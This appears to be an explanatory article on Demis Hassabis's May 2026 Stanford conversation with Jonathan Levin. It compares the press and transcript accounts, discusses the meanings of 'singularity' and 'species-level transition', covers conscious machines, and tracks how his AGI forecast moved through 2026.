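# Demis Hassabis and Jonathan Levin at Stanford, May 2026: AI as a "species-level transition"

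## What was the Stanford conversation?

On 22 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the artificial intelligence laboratory Google DeepMind, held a public conversation with Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, at Stanford's Graduate School of Business (GSB). They talked about Hassabis's career, his laboratory's scientific work with AI, and what he expects from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026), a report in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, opens by quoting him as saying that AI was a "species-level transition" and that it left humanity "little margin for error" over the next decade. It also reports that he thought the technology was advancing about ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution and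 that he called for more international coordination on regulation.

Google DeepMind is a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of the day, known as frontier models. Its models are called Gemini, and its rivals include OpenAI and Anthropic. Most frontier labs keep a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot withdraw it or see what people do with it. Hassabis also spoke a good deal about agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, whereas a chatbot answers questions. One of his examples, according to the Daily's report, was booking a week's holiday across 20 websites. In an interview that same week for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he called agents a "practice run" for AGI.

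### Hosts and speakers

The School of Medicine hosted the event with AI@GSB, the business school dean's initiative on applied AI. The dean, Sarah Soule, introduced Hassabis and spoke about the two schools' joint work on cancer care. In February she had interviewed an earlier guest of the initiative, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. He told her that AI would change the "trajectory of human existence", according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026).

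Jennifer Aaker, a professor at the business school, invited Hassabis. She explained why in a short exchange with Michael McDowell, a producer there, which precedes the conversation in the transcript that McDowell (2026) published. She was drawn most to Hassabis's doctoral research in neuroscience. He had found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain on which memory depends, had lost both their recall of the past and their ability to picture a rich imaginary scene. Aaker wondered what would happen to human imagination if machines took over more of people's planning and remembering.

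Hassabis was a chess prodigy who went into video games in the 1990s, then into neuroscience. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014, as Gizmodo recounted. Two DeepMind systems made him famous. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and it earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By the spring of 2026 he was well known outside his field. A month before the Stanford talk, he appeared with Sebastian Mallaby, author of the biography *The Infinity Machine*, at City Arts' *Sir Demis Hassabis & Sebastian Mallaby* (2026).

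Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while still leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Nolan (2026), reporting the change in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, added that the next flagship Gemini model was months late and that several senior researchers had left for competitors. In May, Hassabis was still the head of a company in the race he described to the students, and had a commercial stake in how important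 people think AI is and in what rules governments write for it.

Levin is an economist known for his work on how firms compete and how auctions and other markets function. He earned his first degree at Stanford in 1994 and led its business school before becoming the university's president in 2024. As an interviewer he was friendly and brief. He asked open questions and rarely followed up, so nobody in the room asked Hassabis for the figures behind his largest claims. Levin's training showed mainly when Hassabis complained that economists were not thinking far enough ahead. Levin recalled the essay in which John Maynard Keynes, during the Depression, tried to imagine the economic life of his grandchildren's generation, and agreed that such attempts are rare.

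### The remark at Google I/O

We can infer that the talk took place on Friday 22 May. The Daily reported on Friday 29 May that it was held "last Friday". During the talk, Levin also mentioned something Hassabis had said "earlier this week", and Hassabis had said it on Tuesday 19 May.

Hassabis made the remark at Google I/O, the company's annual conference for software developers, in nearby Mountain View. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, had welcomed the audience to "the agentic Gemini era", and more than two hours of product announcements followed. Hassabis spoke last. He said that AGI was now on the horizon and that people looking back would realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Reece (2026) copied the passage onto his blog the next day.

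Writers on AI have mostly used "singularity" to mean a runaway process in which machines design better machines until events move too fast for people to follow or predict. Hassabis uses it more loosely, to mean a new human era that begins around the arrival of AGI. He chose the word deliberately. A few hours after the keynote, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that "We debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be authentic about what he was thinking.

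At Stanford, Levin joked that Google's press team might not have been thrilled, and asked Hassabis what he had meant. Hassabis gave two reasons for the phrase. The first was that agents, though still at an early stage, had become useful in people's daily work that year, and several other technologies he had expected later were arriving together. The second was that he thought society needed to hear it, because "we don't have long to prepare". He used the word "foothills" to show how much work remained.

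Hassabis's two explanations of the singularity do not quite match. He told Albergotti it was "the era that we're in", which implies that it has started. At Stanford he described it as the era "in and around" the advent of AGI, which he put a few years off, implying that it has not. The image of foothills fits both explanations because foothills can be part of a mountain or only lead up to it. That may be part of why the line was repeated so widely.

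### The course of the conversation

Levin first asked Hassabis what connected the parts of his career. Hassabis replied that he had wanted to build AI since his teens, as "the ultimate tool for science", and had used every earlier occupation to work toward it. Chess, for example, had taught him to break an ambitious plan into small steps. DeepMind's plan was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. The plan baffled the British venture capitalists who heard it in 2010. Hassabis thought its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well".

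Hassabis then recounted some of DeepMind's history, starting with its first test, the 1970s Atari tennis game Pong. The program had to learn to play from only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, without being told where the ball was or how fast it was moving. For months (Hassabis could not remember whether it was two or six) it did not win a point, losing 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. The company had a couple of million dollars, the founders were taking no salary, and he began to think they had started ten or twenty years too soon. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning games.

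The method that worked was deep reinforcement learning. A neural network finds patterns in the raw input, and reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, uses those patterns to choose actions. Until then, researchers had tried reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems.

DeepMind's next target was Go. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves and scoring them with rules that experts had written by hand. This approach had never worked for Go, where every piece has the same value and strong players judge a position largely by its pattern. AlphaGo learned to judge positions in this way and used those judgements to narrow its search. Hassabis cared less about the victory over Lee Sedol than about the new strategies AlphaGo produced in a game that professionals had studied for centuries. He had been waiting for a machine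 to come up with a novel idea before turning to science, and work on AlphaFold began as soon as the team got home from the match in Seoul.

With proteins, the obstacle was a lack of data. Half a century of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 known structures, compared with some 200 million known proteins, and most researchers thought a solution was at least ten years away. Levin was more curious about why DeepMind then gave the predicted structures away. Hassabis said it had been "obviously the right thing to do".

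Levin next asked about the foothills line, which turned the talk from the past to the future. He then raised surveys in which Americans take a very negative view of AI. Hassabis said the public was right to be concerned, and estimated that the change ahead would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He partly blamed the public mood on other industry leaders, who he thought made predictions with far too much certainty, perhaps in some cases to raise money. He wanted the industry to respond with evidence of AI's benefits. He said there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and do it.

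On regulation, Levin asked whether the frontier labs could still be trusted to restrain themselves while competing at such a pace. Hassabis said that, ideally, the world's best researchers would have built AGI together and slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, while specialised systems such as AlphaFold delivered benefits along the way. In his view, the commercial success of chatbots had ended that hope. Companies were now racing one another, as were the United States and China, and any company that took extra time over safety put itself at a disadvantage. He wanted some form of light, adaptable government involvement and said that he would probably have more to say about it later in the year. In July he proposed an AI standards body, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*.

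Three students asked questions. Arinze, in his second year at the business school, asked how the gains in health and science would reach Africa and the rest of the Global South. Hassabis pointed to AlphaFold's users in 190 countries and to research on neglected diseases. Miki, a senior in the school of sustainability, asked about responsibility for AI's effects on society. Hassabis called on economists and philosophers to begin work now, because he said a world where resources no longer limited people would need a new kind of economic system.

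The last student, Janai, asked Hassabis what he would not want AI to touch. He replied that AI could, in principle, touch nearly everything. He compared it to a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which can carry out any calculation that a definite procedure can specify. He argued that the human brain is roughly such a machine too, which is why people who evolved without cities or science could build both. The comparison implies no timeline. Given this view, he named no subject as off limits and instead described the order in which things should happen. He said developers should first build AI as a tool. Scientists could use it to define consciousness rigorously, and society could then decide whether to cross a "second Rubicon" and make machines that at least seem conscious. He does not think present systems are conscious, but he acknowledged that others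 disagree.

Levin closed by asking what Hassabis would study if he were a student again. Hassabis thought mathematics, computer science and the other sciences would still be worth studying for at least the next ten years, since people who understand how the tools work will get more out of them. He urged everyone else to experiment, because the labs are so busy building AI that they have barely explored what existing models can do. Finally, he advised ignoring anyone who claims the future is already decided.

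### The three records

The Daily's report came out on 29 May, a week after the event, and ended with the reactions of two students in the audience. By 5 June the business school had posted a video of the event on YouTube. On 18 June it released the conversation as a podcast episode, with a software-generated transcript that staff had lightly edited.

McDowell warned readers that the transcript might contain errors or omissions. It omits Dean Soule's introduction. It also renders Seoul as "SOL" and gives Hassabis's date for the arrival of AGI as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", almost certainly a mishearing of 2030. These mishearings are easy to correct from context. A harder problem is that several remarks in the Daily's report, including "species-level transition", have no counterpart in the transcript.

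## Did Hassabis say "species-level transition", and what would it mean?

Hassabis may well have said "species-level transition", but the only source for the wording is The Stanford Daily. The newspaper put sixteen of his remarks in quotation marks. Five of them also appear, almost word for word, in the transcript that McDowell published: the foothills line, the public being "right to be concerned", AI as the "ultimate tool for science", AlphaGo as the start of the modern AI era, and the plan to solve intelligence and then everything else. The other eleven do not appear in the transcript, including "species-level transition" and "little margin for error", the two phrases quoted in the article's first sentence.

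| Subject | Newspaper's report | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | "foothills of the singularity" | The same phrase |
| Public worry | "right to be concerned" | The same phrase |
| Industrial Revolution | About ten times faster | Ten times faster, with ten times the impact |
| Kind of change | "species-level transition" | "a new human era" |
| Danger | "little margin for error" over the next decade | The next few years are "very critical" |
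| Precedents | Nuclear weapons and climate change | Neither |
| Misuse | The "bad actor problem" of open-source AI | A "dual purpose technology"; nothing on open source |
| Regulation | "smart, targeted" rules | "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" |
| Coordination | International, within five to ten years | Cooperation on safety, with no period given |
| The race | Nothing | A prisoner's dilemma; CERN as the better alternative |

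Some of the differences between the newspaper's account and the transcript are matters of emphasis. Hassabis compared both the speed and the size of the change with the Industrial Revolution, but the newspaper reported only the speed. It also said he disagreed with people in the industry who call the risks overblown, whereas in the transcript he made a different but compatible complaint about peers who are "way too certain" in their predictions.

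The transcript also lacks whole subjects that The Stanford Daily reported. According to the newspaper, Hassabis said that he had no wish for an AI friend and that empathy and mentorship are uniquely human work. He thought an AI tutor could get a student "80% there in terms of knowledge" but could not supply the inspiration. He estimated that producing AlphaFold's structures by hand would have taken 10,000 PhDs. In the newspaper's account, he closed by saying that people should not become a "passive recipient of the technology", whereas in the transcript he closed by telling students to double down on their own agency. The two endings make much the same point, but light trimming could not have turned one into the other.

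### Why the two accounts differ

The simplest explanation is loose quotation, but it doesn't account for the 10,000 PhDs or the holiday booked across 20 websites, since nothing in the transcript could have been reworded into either. A reporter working from notes may still have compressed other remarks by Hassabis and put quotation marks around the result. "Smart, targeted" is close to "smart regulation", and "species-level transition" would be a fair compression of his remark that AGI will "effectively be a new human era". The article also shows signs of haste. It calls AlphaGo one of the most prolific "goal models", presumably meaning Go models, and says DeepMind's program failed for months to win a game of Pong, whereas Hassabis spoke of failing to win a point.

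The business school may have cut the missing remarks. Its staff edited the transcript and left out the dean's introduction. Some of the remarks would fit naturally in Hassabis's answer to Janai, the last student to ask a question. She wanted to know what he held sacred, and his views on friendship and mentorship would have answered her more directly than his reply about Turing machines did.

The video makes this explanation less likely. Recall's *A Conversation with Demis Hassabis, Co-Founder and CEO of Google DeepMind* (2026) is a machine-made summary of the recording that the school posted on YouTube, introductions included. It is detailed enough to include a passing remark about plant proteins, but it doesn't mention AI friends, AI tutors, nuclear weapons or open-source software. A summary could easily omit a phrase but is less likely to omit that many subjects, so anyone who cut them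 probably cut them from the video as well.

The remaining possibility is that the newspaper mixed in remarks from another occasion. Hassabis had said similar things elsewhere. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he worried that open-source AI would make it harder to stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends". Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026) reports that he told the BBC at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks".

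A sentence in McDowell's transcript may refer to a separate session at Stanford. While explaining the dangers of the race between companies, Hassabis said "we talked about some of this in the room". He may only have meant Levin's question, in which Levin had just mentioned the labs' "breakneck competition". He could also have meant a smaller meeting before the public talk, or conversations ten or fifteen years earlier, the period he had just been describing. The newspaper mentioned no second session and placed everything it reported at the talk.

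A separate session, or cuts made to the video too, would explain the full set of missing remarks better than loose quotation, though loose quotation may still account for the two headline phrases. Hassabis tends to reuse lines he likes. He used the foothills line at Google I/O, at Stanford and in his July essay on regulation, and he has often compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Neither headline phrase appears in the essay or in Abram's hour-long interview with him, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, recorded about ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. So "species-level transition" does not seem to be one of his set phrases.

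None of this is evidence that the reporter invented anything. The Stanford Daily updated the article 79 minutes after posting it and added no correction notice. Anyone quoting the phrase should attribute it to the newspaper. An argument about what Hassabis believes should start from his words in his own essay or a recording.

### The claim about the last generation to need jobs

A much less accurate version of the talk spread in China. In that version, Hassabis told Stanford that people born in the 2000s might be the last in history who need to look for work. On 24 June, the Chinese technology site TMTPost responded with *诺奖得主斯坦福对谈全景还原* ("Nobel laureate's Stanford conversation, fully reconstructed"), which said the claim had touched many people's anxieties and led to misreadings. The article included a complete translation of the talk and a link to the video.

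The transcript contains no such prediction. Hassabis called the students the first generation to grow up "AI native" and compared them to his own generation, which grew up with computers. He expected those who used the tools well to be almost "super powered" for at least the next ten years. He thought AI might change the nature of jobs, with more small entrepreneurial ventures and fewer big companies, but added "I don't know".

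"Species-level transition" is consistent with the rest of what Hassabis said, but the claim about jobs is not. When Levin asked what students should study for their careers, Hassabis recommended mathematics and computer science, which would be odd advice for people who would never need a job. The idea of a last generation could easily have come from combining his remark about a first generation with his comments elsewhere in the conversation about a post-scarcity world, in which resources no longer limit what people can have.

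### What "singularity" meant before Hassabis used it

The older meaning goes back to a 1965 argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

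The argument depends on an assumption about how hard each improvement is. Progress speeds up if each new generation of machines finds the next step easier, or only slightly harder. But if improvements get harder faster than the machines get smarter, progress slows down, even with machines doing all the design work. Good's definition does not determine which would happen.

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the event. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which the ordinary rules stop giving usable answers. He thought people would similarly be unable to predict events after minds greater than their own arrived. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He thought this intelligence could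 come from a single machine, large computer networks, biological improvements to the brain, or people working so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman.

Hassabis uses Vinge's word, "singularity", but Vinge expected the human era to end, while Hassabis expects a new one to begin. Hassabis also sets a lower threshold. Good and Vinge were writing about intelligence beyond any human's, while Hassabis ties his singularity to AGI, which has to match the brain's abilities. Good's feedback loop does appear in Hassabis's July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he warned that people would need safeguards to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems". He expects self-improvement to be one of the new era's hazards, but he does not define the era by it.

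This looser usage is easier to defend but harder to test. An intelligence explosion would have measurable signs, such as each generation of AI taking less time to build than the one before. A new era has no agreed beginning, and people usually name eras long after they start. At Stanford, Hassabis imagined looking back from ten years ahead, but in July he imagined looking back from "the decades to come". Readers who knew the word from Vinge may have thought he was predicting runaway machines.

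### Three readings of "species-level"

Biologists use "species level" when they classify organisms. Applied to a change in history, the phrase could mean that the change will affect every human being, that it will alter what a human life is like, or that it will alter the human species as a unit of evolution. These claims differ greatly in strength. Three earlier changes, the control of fire, farming and writing, help show what AI would have to do for each claim to be true.

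**A "species-level transition" could mean a change that affects everyone.** Hassabis told Levin that AI is "going to affect all of humanity," and gave this as a reason why a few companies or nations should not keep the benefits for themselves. Fire, farming and writing all fit this meaning, given enough time. People controlled fire hundreds of thousands of years ago, and no known society of recent times has lived without it. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago and now feeds almost everyone. Writing spread more slowly. Around 1900, more than 5,000 years after its invention, most of the world's adults still could not read, although by then written laws and contracts governed much of their lives.

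On this reading, "species-level" describes only how far a change reaches, so electricity and antibiotics would qualify too. AI would stand out mainly for its speed, since Hassabis expects a change on this scale within about a decade. Whether the comparison with the Industrial Revolution supports a claim that large is a separate question, which depends on calculations about growth.

"Species-level transition" could mean **a change in what human life is**, which is the reading that best fits Hassabis's recorded words. At Stanford he said that once people had solved the technical and economic problems of AGI, they would face harder questions about virtue, meaning and purpose. In the July essay, he asked "how might even the human condition itself change?" and compared AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire. Jennifer Aaker, who had invited him, made a similar point in her exchange with McDowell,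 saying that the choices people make now might alter "the nature of human existence".

Fire is the best of the three comparisons for this purpose, and electricity is fairly weak. Fire gave people warmth, light after dark and protection from animals. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has argued that it also changed our ancestors' bodies, because cooked food yields more energy, which allowed them to evolve smaller guts and larger brains. Other researchers dispute his dates, because clear traces of regular fire use are more recent than the anatomical changes he wants to explain.

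Farming also changed bodies a little. For example, some herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. It had a larger effect on how people lived, bringing permanent settlements, stored wealth and diseases caught from livestock. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, so a change of this kind can be profound without improving life for the people living through it. Writing let people keep laws, debts and discoveries outside anyone's memory. Aaker's worry about machines taking over planning and remembering resembles one in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful.

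All three changes qualify, but none took effect within ten years. People adapted to them over many generations, mostly without knowing that anything unusual was happening. But if Hassabis is right about the pace, one generation would have to adapt to AI within its own lifetime, and would know it was living through the change. That seems to be the main thing "species-level transition" can add to "new human era".

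The strongest reading takes "species" literally, as a transition to a new kind of evolutionary unit. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that in some of the largest steps in the history of life, things that had once reproduced separately joined into a larger whole and afterwards could reproduce only as part of it. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells became the tissues of animals and plants. Close to two billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and its descendants are the mitochondria that release energy in our cells. Mitochondria can no longer live alone, and in humans they keep only 37 genes of their own.

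Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes an argument by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". They envision a feedback loop in which people shape AI, AI increasingly shapes what people think and do, and each comes to depend on the other. Humans could end up as components of a larger entity that AI coordinates, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, although Rainey and Hochberg think it is hard to predict how far such a transition would be adaptive. The history of mitochondria suggests a further worry, that a merger can succeed as an organism while the smaller partner loses nearly all its independence.

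The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group on the idea. The group discussed symbiosis as an alternative to the two usual stories about AI, in which machines either dominate people or serve them.

Dependence alone does not make a new evolutionary individual. Maize cannot scatter its own seeds and would soon die out without farmers, and whole civilisations have depended on maize. But farmers and maize each produce their own offspring, so natural selection can still act on them separately. For humans and AI to pass the test, they would have to reproduce as a unit, with differences between units that offspring inherit. Today, children do not inherit their parents' chatbot, companies train new models on their own schedule, and the same model serves millions of unrelated people. AI that shaped each child's development and passed from one generation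 of a family to the next would come closer.

Fire and farming both fail this test, but writing is a harder case. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry put human societies with language at the end of their list, partly because language created a new way of passing information between generations. Writing extended that process, and AI may extend it again. AI could reasonably be added to the list if a new form of inheritance is enough, but it is nowhere near qualifying if a transition requires people to lose the ability to reproduce on their own.

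Four months after the Stanford talk, Google published an essay that used this evolutionary vocabulary. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for researchers inside and outside the company to work on large questions about AGI, opened on 16 September 2026, as Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. Eight days later, it released *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, in which Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that major transitions in life on Earth, from multicellular organisms to human culture, have been highly social, and that the next "intelligence explosion" will be too. They suggest that AGI might arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can alone, which is closer to Vinge's networks than to Good's single machine.

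Even so, Bratton and colleagues write of people learning to govern and "live within" a network of agents. Such a society could transform human life while its members stayed biologically separate. We also can't learn from the essay what Hassabis meant in May. In his own description of a good future, people and machines remain separate and AGI is still a tool. When Abram asked him to imagine the world after AGI, he described people with much longer and healthier lives, nearly free energy and spacecraft fuelled from seawater, with AGI perhaps "in our pockets".

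### Conscious machines as a separate decision

Hassabis told Janai that developers should build AI as a tool first, and that society should decide about conscious machines later, once scientists had a rigorous definition of consciousness. He said the tools alone were "enough of a challenge already". He called the later decision a "second Rubicon", implying that the first is AGI itself. The Rubicon is the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war. Hassabis thought both steps were enormous and did not want people to take them together without realizing they were separate.

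The proposal depends on the premise that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. Intelligence here is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Consciousness is having experiences, so that being in pain or seeing red feels like something. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists could not work out for decades, yet hardly anyone thinks it has feelings. A newborn baby can solve almost no problems, but most people are confident that it can suffer. Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also separates the two in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, in which case a machine could become extremely capable without ever feeling anything.

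One objection starts from another of Hassabis's beliefs, that the brain is roughly a Turing machine and so everything it does is computation. He told Abram that neuroscientists had looked for quantum effects in the brain and found none, so it was unclear what an AI system could not eventually mimic. If the brain produces consciousness by computing, then some computation is enough to produce it. A system with all the brain's cognitive abilities might end up performing that computation whether or not its makers wanted it to.

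Hassabis could reply that an AGI might match human abilities without doing what the brain does, just as two programs can produce the same sorted list by different procedures. In the same interview, he also allowed that the human mind may have unique features. So the objection does not show that AGI would be conscious, only that keeping consciousness out may not be the simple "choice" he described to the students. Engineers cannot deliberately avoid a computation unless they know which one to avoid, and under his plan they would learn that only after building the tools.

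Scientists cannot yet settle the matter. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that the two dominant theories of consciousness reach opposing conclusions about engineered artifacts. Global workspace theory holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. If that is right, a machine built to share information this way could be conscious. A general-purpose intelligence might well need to be built this way, which would make Hassabis's premise doubtful. Integrated information theory would support his premise, because it holds that consciousness depends on a physical pattern of cause and effect that ordinary digital chips largely lack, whatever software they run.

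There is disagreement within Hassabis's own laboratory too. Alexander Lerchner, a senior staff scientist at DeepMind, has argued that no computational system will ever be conscious. This need not conflict with Hassabis's talk of AGI, because Hassabis defines AGI by what it can do and thinks it is possible without consciousness. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind paper argues LLMs will never be conscious* presented the two as apparently in conflict. Lerchner's conclusion matters more for the second Rubicon. If he is right, engineers working with computers could only ever build systems that seem conscious but aren't, and society would be deciding whether to permit those.

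The proposal is most practical if it concerns that appearance, because a rule about how AI systems present themselves would not have to wait for a definition of consciousness. Companies cannot yet test whether a model has experiences, but they can train it to talk about its feelings or to avoid doing so, and Hassabis told the students that the leading chatbots already reflect different opinions on the subject. Such a rule would not resolve the moral problem. If a tool did turn out to have experiences, training it never to mention them would make them harder to discover. Hassabis did not say who would decide on society's behalf. The tests he proposed in July cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception by agents, but not consciousness.

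## How near did he say AGI was, and how does that forecast stand?

Hassabis told Levin that AGI was "only a few years away" and then gave a date of 2030, plus or minus a year. The transcript has the year wrong, but the news site Decrypt printed it correctly. AI has advanced fast enough since May to make 2029 to 2031 look more reasonable than it did then, and in October Hassabis moved his estimate earlier. The main doubt is about abilities that he has said are missing, which the year's most impressive results barely tested.

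He did not explain to Levin how he arrived at 2030. In McDowell's transcript, he gave the date just before explaining the foothills line, when he pointed to useful agents and to developments that had arrived earlier than he expected. He did not name those developments, though he said the leading labs could see what else the agents needed. Such surprises are a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but not to choose 2030 over 2028 or 2034. The year also dates back to DeepMind's beginnings, as Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that its founders had thought of AGI as a 20-year project when they started in 2010.

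### How the forecast moved

At first sight, his estimate fell quickly over ten months. He gave the earliest figure below at a conference in San Francisco and the latest in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* reported the conference figure.

| When | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "5 to 10 years away" | 2030 to 2035 |
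| January 2026, Davos | Still on about the same timeline as a 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| Later in the same Davos session | "five to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026, his essay | "probably only a few short years away" | No number |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

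Much of the change in his forecast before October was in the wording. Both January figures come from one half-hour session at the World Economic Forum, transcribed in dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Taken literally, they conflict, because five to ten years from January 2026 starts in 2031, and he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about then. He was speaking loosely. The date he gave at Stanford agrees with the 50% figure if 2030 is the middle of his estimate, so he may have believed much the same thing in January and in May.

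The late end of his range did move, from 2035 in December to 2031 at Stanford. But he gave no probability for the Stanford window, and people who say "plus or minus a year" in conversation often don't mean to rule out two. Other interviews from the period are no more exact. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a newsletter's summary of an interview with Semafor, gives a range that includes nearly all his other figures for 2026. In a conversation with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, which The AI Corner summarised after he had left the chief executive's job, he again put the odds at about 50% for 2030.

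Hassabis presented his October forecast as a revision. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as Kanchwala quotes him in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The Journal gave his earlier estimate as three to five years. Counted from the Stanford talk, that runs from May 2029 to May 2031, which is close to what he told Levin. The October forecast moved the near end of that range about seven months earlier and the far end about nineteen months earlier, so he changed the predicted dates and did not just subtract the five months that had passed since the talk.

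### What would count as AGI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who founded the rival laboratory xAI, have both given earlier dates than Hassabis for what sound like more capable machines. Hassabis's standard for AGI is only the abilities of an ordinary brain. In 2025 Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a human can do, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. At Davos he said he did not expect that forecast to be far off. Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years.

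Hassabis expects AGI later than Amodei and Musk do because his definition requires all of these abilities, so the date depends on the weakest one. Amodei and Musk set a high standard for performance, but a machine could meet it while remaining poor at some things most people find easy. At Davos, Hassabis said he also included robotics. In the October interview, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) ("'It's soon': head of Google DeepMind changes his forecast for general AI"), he said AGI would differ from present models in reasoning consistently and offering original ideas. A system that proved theorems at a Nobel laureate's level but could not learn a new job from a month of doing it might meet Amodei's standard but would not meet Hassabis's.

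Under other definitions, AGI would arrive sooner. A council on AGI at the World Economic Forum uses a working definition that covers human-like cognitive tasks in "a range of digital settings", which leaves out robots. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council's work, said early in 2026 that some systems could already do this to some extent. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Its GPT-6 Astra model did extremely well on a set of puzzles, but EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the scores did not show whether it met that standard. OpenAI had not published a result for the model on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

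Hassabis and Amodei disagree about more than definitions. Amodei told the Davos audience that their difference came down to "how fast you close the loop on coding". By closing the loop he meant having AI write the code and do the research that produce the next AI, which then does the same work faster. Hassabis accepted that this could work in coding and mathematics, but said "you may need AGI itself" to do it in messier fields. If he is right, self-improvement cannot first bring AI to human level in those fields, which weakens Amodei's main reason for expecting an early date.

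Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test to check for the originality he wants. Reports give two versions. In Kanchwala's, developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis, taken off the shelf by Google, changes his tune on AGI"; 程, 2026) describes a version in which the knowledge stops before 1901 and the targets are Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity. The 1911 version is easier in one respect, because the system would start with Einstein's most important clue, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which he had published by then.

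Either version would be hard to run fairly. Today's models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. A single modern footnote in that data could also reveal the answer. The test is more useful for explaining Hassabis's view that an AGI must be able to find a theory nobody has yet asked it to prove.

### The mathematics of 2026

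AI systems have solved several famous open problems since the Stanford talk. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about tracing routes through a network so that they cover every link exactly twice. OpenAI then proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 agents found that proof in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits the proof to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude.

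These results are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly, and they support Hassabis's account of how it would improve. He had said at Davos that mathematics and coding would be easier to automate than the natural sciences because their output is verifiable. A computer can check a formal proof in full, so a system can try an enormous number of approaches and keep what works, whereas a chemist has to make a promising compound before testing it.

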